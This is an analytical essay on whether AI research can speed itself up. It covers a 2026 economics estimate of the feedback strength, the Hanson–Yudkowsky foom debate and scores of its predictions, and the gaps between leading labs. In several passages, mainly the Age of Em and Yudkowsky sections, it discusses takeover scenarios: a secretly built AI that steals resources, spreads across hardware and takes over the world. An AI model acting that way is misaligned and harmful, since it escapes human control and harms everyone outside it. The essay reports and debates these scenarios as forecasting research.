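The simple model leaves out the need for experiments. AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea will help. This takes chips, which may be in short supply. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its products and 90 per cent for experiments, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

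Thorstad points out that one bottleneck is enough to limit the whole process. If AI researchers could think instantly but still had to wait for the same experiments, the experiments would limit how fast they made progress.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later worked with Cunningham on the 2026 paper, tried to find out whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They looked at how AI companies had changed their mix of staff and computing power when relative prices changed, and used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when it can't replace it at all. Their first method gave about 2.6, which would mean that adding many more AI researchers would speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. When they accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models,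 they got about zero. The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and the data did not show which method was right.

There is some evidence for the pessimistic answer. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods had helped large models more than small ones, with yearly gains in efficiency of about 2.5 times at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why this matters:

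capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. But raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 does nothing at all, since the better algorithms need a bigger computer. AI researchers in this position would have to wait for chips, just as people do.

An optimist about rapid progress can answer that more efficient software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, a laboratory can train twice as many on the same chips. A better researcher may also choose better experiments and abandon bad ones earlier. These gains help if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models. If they are not, laboratories use the freed computing power for ever larger experiments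 and the shortage remains.

Companies can also buy more chips, and have done so on a huge scale. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not. But a takeoff that depends on this loop will take longer than a weekend, because factories and power stations have to be built and projects need planning approval. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition.

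### How strong the feedback was in 2026

By 2026 economists no longer had to guess entirely from chips and chess, because AI was already helping to build AI. In September Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and eight other economists asked whether this help was strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

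*r* × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. They set *r* at about 1, because software efficiency had been tripling each year and research effort had been growing about as fast. They put the third number at 6.5 points per natural-log unit of software efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

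Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For the feedback to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. The economists had no direct measurement of this, so they looked at a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points below Opus 4.8, and studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). To reach 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have had to become more than ten times as productive.

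In the model of doublings, these figures mean that doubling software efficiency made research about 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast. With an *h* of 2, each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the last if nobody hired more people or bought more chips. AI was speeding up the work, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration on its own.

The calculation is very rough, as the paper acknowledges. It uses the tripling of software efficiency from a 2024 study of one stage of training, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain each year for the whole process. If that estimate is right and research effort grew no faster than the paper assumed, *r* is about 2.1 rather than 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent a point, which puts Anthropic's 9 per cent above it.

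But the fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey of technical workers from early 2026, respondents put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4 per cent a point, which is too low for either estimate. Self-reports in this field also have a bad record. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

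Anthropic also reported that the amount of code its engineers merged each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so the company's comparison of Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research is more relevant. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If this holds up outside Anthropic, AI is starting to acquire some of the judgement many people expected it to lack about which ideas are worth trying.

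Tests of AI on whole research tasks give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they often fail at complex debugging. In one large study, expert reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with ideas from human researchers. Another study had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

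If AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others, progress will probably speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose that running a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the model becomes less than twice as efficient, and further work on the same step gains almost nothing. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of what a chip can do can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

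AI also improves most easily at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress may accelerate in those "narrow" abilities first, while abilities with slower and vaguer feedback keep improving at about the old pace. A laboratory might then have software that excels at making AI cheaper to train but is not much better than before at running a hospital. Those other abilities could still catch up if the narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new work from very few examples.

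Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60 per cent that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would satisfy the model's assumption about who does the research, but progress could still slow down if *h* were above 2. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and software, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting other events, gave 8 per cent.

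The feedback was probably getting stronger in 2026. AI companies could measure it far better than outsiders can, because they know how fast their software improves and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, but they have published only fragments of this information. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the starting share, which cannot have been more than 1 per cent.

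## Would one project outrun the rest of the world?

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the gains could go to a whole industry instead of one machine. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was mostly about which of these would happen. In a post the two reprinted, Yudkowsky said he expected one AI to improve within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else around. He noted that most critics objected to the predicted speed, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that the improvement would be confined to one AI.

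Later summaries often leave out this distinction. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, with one invention leading to the next over decades, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the railway. But Hanson also thought the economy might afterwards double about every month. He expected the world to change very quickly and doubted that a single project would control the result.

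### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the November posts with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it spends millions of dollars improving them this way. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

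Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying such a plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a skilled team and understood the uses of computers long before most people did. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

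Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because a better text editor didn't change its users' brains, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking. This is a real difference, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about what such an AI could do. But it does suggest that a small team can have the right idea years before everyone else and still not get far ahead of them.

Hanson also drew evidence from the history of growth. Humans, farming and industry had each sped up growth by a roughly similar factor, but the advantage of being first seemed to have shrunk. The form of life that all living things share appears to have wiped out every rival, while many others were able to catch up with the first farmers and the first industrial countries. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage mainly to leaks of information. People copy what works, common standards make copying easier,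 and a firm that buys parts from others shares some of its success with its suppliers.

He also listed conditions that let one competitor dominate, such as quality depending on a few crucial choices or each win making the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some conditions of his own, including how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its abilities. So they largely agreed on what would make a takeoff local and disagreed about whether AI would have those features.

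### A machine that improves its own mind

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a design process from its products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats did not redesign natural selection. Nor had science redesigned the human brain. He thought progress had sped up on the rare occasions when a product did improve the process that made it, as when sex evolved or humans invented science.

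An AI could make such improvements routinely. Suppose someone asks it to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI also has to store and retrieve its own memories, so it can install the solution and approach the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to start when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. The AI might also find a lot of hardware already available. He contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold in about five million years, with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

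Hanson tried to summarise Yudkowsky's argument as the claim that a system, however small at first, eventually wins if it grows faster than everything else. Yudkowsky answered in terms of a threshold, as in his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. To put Hanson's version into numbers, suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's capability and doubles every month, while the rest of the world doubles every year. The project must gain about ten doublings on the others to catch up, and it gains 11/12 of a doubling a month, so this takes roughly 11 months. The argument works only if nobody else learns to grow that fast in the meantime.

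Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why AIs wouldn't share their advances, and he pointed to the variety of AI designs. He had been to AGI conferences and could hardly imagine any two of the systems there exchanging what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Improvements to one AI's code would be even harder to sell to an AI with different code. AIs clever enough to translate such improvements would already be able to do AI theory, so he expected the explosion to have begun by then.

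He also doubted that the economy Hanson seemed to expect, with many specialised AIs trading their skills, could exist. An AI that did biology research as people do would need abilities that also let it learn many other jobs. Expecting it to do only biology was like expecting a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If such an economy did arise, he thought people would still lose out, because no AI would spend a subjective year explaining something to a human in return for a slow answer that was probably wrong. This means that some dangers of advanced AI do not depend on who is right about locality.

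### Known patterns or a new mechanism

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how anyone could know such things. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent theories about the distant future, and wanted people to use only ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Economists had spent decades testing theories of growth against data and against each other, while Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation was new and only he had tested it.

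Hanson ran a small test of Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the process of optimisation drive history, he reasoned, the great events in the fossil record should mostly be changes of that kind. Of five such events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, he found that perhaps two qualified. He argued that farming fitted no better, since the obvious improvement to human thinking from that period was writing, and few early farmers could write. Yudkowsky protested that he hadn't been thinking of farming and that Hanson was reading too much into his words. Hanson then asked why a future change of this kind should cause a speed-up if past ones had not.

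Yudkowsky answered the general point by arguing that several explanations can fit a familiar pattern equally well and still predict different futures. Moore's Law might describe how chips improve with time, with rising investment, or with how much thinking researchers do. All three have always increased together, so the historical record can't show which one the improvement depends on. As in his old doubling argument, he asked Hanson whether Moore's Law would have kept to the same schedule if computers had been doing the research since 1970.

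Hanson offered his own paper on growth with machine intelligence, which used one of the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky objected that the machine workers in it became cheaper but never thought faster than people, when faster thinking was the whole question. In late 2008, he compared relying on standard models to using a financial model in which house prices cannot fall.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Hanson's method permitted only tested ideas, so it had trouble with anything untested, and he admitted that observers before humans evolved might not have had the right ideas to predict humans. But Yudkowsky's method made it hard to prove him wrong. He refused to calculate how a takeoff would go because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks, and offered only the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM." Hanson's method at least produced expectations about ordinary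 technology that people could check before a superintelligence existed.

### Jane Street and *The Age of Em*

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in June 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson claimed his win with some embarrassment, remarking that contrarians usually win such debates. Chris Hallquist later typed up much of Yudkowsky's side as *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, because he thought it stated the position well and concisely.

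At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing programs from a mind able to take off, and that perhaps only one or two of them were very important. He also argued that better-designed brains let humans outcompete animals that have had millions of years more practice. Hanson replied by asking the audience to picture a group of people with still better brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would outcompete them because it had accumulated so much more knowledge.

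Someone who had followed the debate argued against Hanson that one project could get far ahead even if AI needs a great many small insights, because the first AI to surpass the best human at AI research might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week. This seems right, and it means that Hanson's case depends less on the size of the insights than on how quickly other people learn of them. Writing on Econlib, Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way if it arrived at all, but he was surprised that Hanson found one plausible.

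Hanson restated his objections in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson wrote that the scenario he was attacking "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot." In that scenario, a small team finds a powerful new AI design and keeps it secret. Within days to months, the AI becomes better than everyone else combined at innovating or at stealing resources, and it takes over the world.

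The resemblance proves nothing, but Hanson also gave fifteen reasons in a single sentence. Several were about AI. He wrote that in sixty years the overall design of AI programs had made only a modest difference to how well they worked, that new designs were becoming rarer, and that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms. He also argued that humans probably beat other primates by sharing culture, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson's remark about new designs was also poorly timed, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, the following year.

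Another reader, the futurist J. Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right about locality but wrong to expect emulations before AI. Hall had predicted in an earlier book that AI would begin to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in, much as they did in aviation after the public saw the Wright brothers fly. The results would attract more money. This is also a feedback loop, but it depends on investors and leaves room for many companies.

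### What each side got right

The debate contains many smaller predictions about what AI would be like before any takeoff, and these are easier to check.

| Subject | Hanson's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designs settle on a standard, and no single design matters very much | A few deep insights make the difference |
| Data | AI needs a vast store of human knowledge | A good enough design can quickly relearn it or do better |
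| Computing power | Cheaper hardware drives much of the progress | A 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as clever as a person's |
| Team size | A large community of builders and users | Possibly one small team |
| Generality | Many AIs, each skilled in its own field | One mind that can learn many jobs |
| Sharing of gains | Improvements spread by copying and trade | Improvements mostly stay where they began |

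(Hanson's view of generality is in Yudkowsky's words, and Yudkowsky warned that he might have got it wrong.)

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a LessWrong member reviewed the debate in 2023 by asking, for each prediction, which man's followers would have been more surprised by later events. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though the result could range from a tie to a clear win for him, depending on which subjects one considers important.

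Yudkowsky clearly won two points that are not in the table. Hanson had admired the hand-typed Cyc database, while Yudkowsky had called most of its contents "bogus". Language models were developed without Cyc, and by 2011 Hanson had already conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. Hanson had also thought it slightly more likely than not that emulations would come before hand-coded AI. Emulations were still far off in 2023, though both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

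On data, Yudkowsky claimed victory in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world without studying a single human game. In three days of playing against itself it passed everything that people had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a narrow tool could improve quickly. Go is also a game that a computer can simulate perfectly. DeepMind's program for the more complicated game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. (The 2023 review says the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, but that one learned from scratch, by playing against itself.)

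Language models are much more general than any of these, and they learn from much of what people have written. This strongly supports Hanson's view that AI would need human knowledge. But the models acquired that knowledge through a learning algorithm, as Yudkowsky had insisted they must, and newer models also improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. If practice eventually matters more than human text, AlphaGo Zero will look like a better guide than it did in 2023.

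Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He had guessed that even a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough for a human-level mind. Modern neural networks took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before, and the computing power behind the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. Some readers of the review defended him, and one argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with papers from 2023 than with chips from 2023. Yudkowsky himself said researchers needed huge computers because they were not clever enough to manage with less. He may be right, and a superintelligence might one day write a program that proves it, but he was wrong in 2008 about what human researchers would do.

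The evidence on team size is mixed. The transformer paper had eight authors, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a few people with a deep insight. But Google published the idea and it soon spread through the field, which fits Hanson's picture of leaks. OpenAI then needed more than 200 people and over 100 million dollars to turn it into GPT-4. Sam Altman said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, though one reader of the review thought the main difference was more computing power. On either account, a handful of programmers working alone, as the Institute once planned, would probably not be enough.

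Yudkowsky was right about generality, since the same language model can now draft a contract and debug a program. He later said that the outcome had favored his position even more than he had argued, because such simple networks had turned out to be so general. The reviewer searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered making about this and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky certainly hadn't expected neural networks to be the method. In 2008 he asked, "Who's going to trust a giant messy undocumented neural network", meaning an emulated human brain, and companies now use artificial ones widely. Generality also makes a lead more valuable, because a company with the best general model is ahead in many fields at once.

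The prediction about whether gains spread bears most directly on locality. Hanson had said that new technologies start with many designs and then settle on one, as cars did after early competition from steam. AI settled on the transformer, and an improvement to it can now help with text, speech and images. Researchers can also attach a vision system to an existing language model, or even merge two related networks by averaging the numbers inside them.

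Several commenters still gave this point to Yudkowsky, saying that averaging works only if the networks share a starting point and some early training, and that companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Nobody can easily move a single fact from one model to a competitor's. These objections are correct about how models store knowledge, but they matter less for locality. Gains also spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and text written by one model that another company uses for training, and any one of these routes would be enough to support Hanson's argument.

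Yudkowsky also listed some things that "shouldn't happen" if he was right. In one, programmers push an AI that can't usefully modify itself up to the human level and then somewhat beyond it, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. He thought even the first half of this was unlikely, and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. The language models of 2026 come close to this scenario. They are better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, and people still direct most of the work of improving them. But they are not yet better than the best people at AI research as a whole, so the prediction hasn't quite failed.

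Neither man seems to have changed his mind much. In 2014 Hanson answered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events since then had fit his views better than Hanson's, though he admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much sooner than he had argued. One reader of the 2023 review agreed with him, and thought his mistakes could be repaired but Hanson's position was hard to defend. Another suspected that predictions this hard to score were closer to astrology than to forecasting.

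### How far ahead the leaders have been

So far no AI project has pulled away from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at or near the top for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then the lead on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has changed repeatedly, mostly among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the best models anybody can download trailed the best closed models by about a year, and in October 2025 it put the average gap on its index at about three months. The gap may be wider in practice, since developers can train a model to do well on known tests.

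Hanson would have expected this, and it counts against the view that the first company with a good general AI would soon be out of reach. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion that has not begun. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local once an AI did its own research, and so far people have done most of the research. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and use the same kinds of chips, so it isn't surprising that the companies stay close together.

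A gap of a few months could also matter much more if progress sped up. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart, and the capability of each doubles at regular intervals. The leader is then 2^(gap ÷ doubling time) times as capable as the follower.

| Time to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month gap |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
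| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

A follower that does exactly what the leader did three months earlier is a slightly worse competitor at a doubling a year, but hardly a competitor at all at a doubling a week. So Hanson could be right that everyone eventually copies the leader and still be wrong about who ends up in control. A fast AI might also shrink the gap by helping the follower copy, but the follower would need enough chips to use what it copied, and chip factories take years to build.

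The published rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts, so its competitors could study the results but not the model. UberTool planned to use its best tools privately and keep improving them, and a company whose AI does much of its research has a similar reason to do so. It also has a reason to sell access, since customers help pay for expensive chips. If companies begin to keep their best models private for longer, and the gaps between companies widen as AI takes over more of the research, Yudkowsky's prediction will look much better than it does now.
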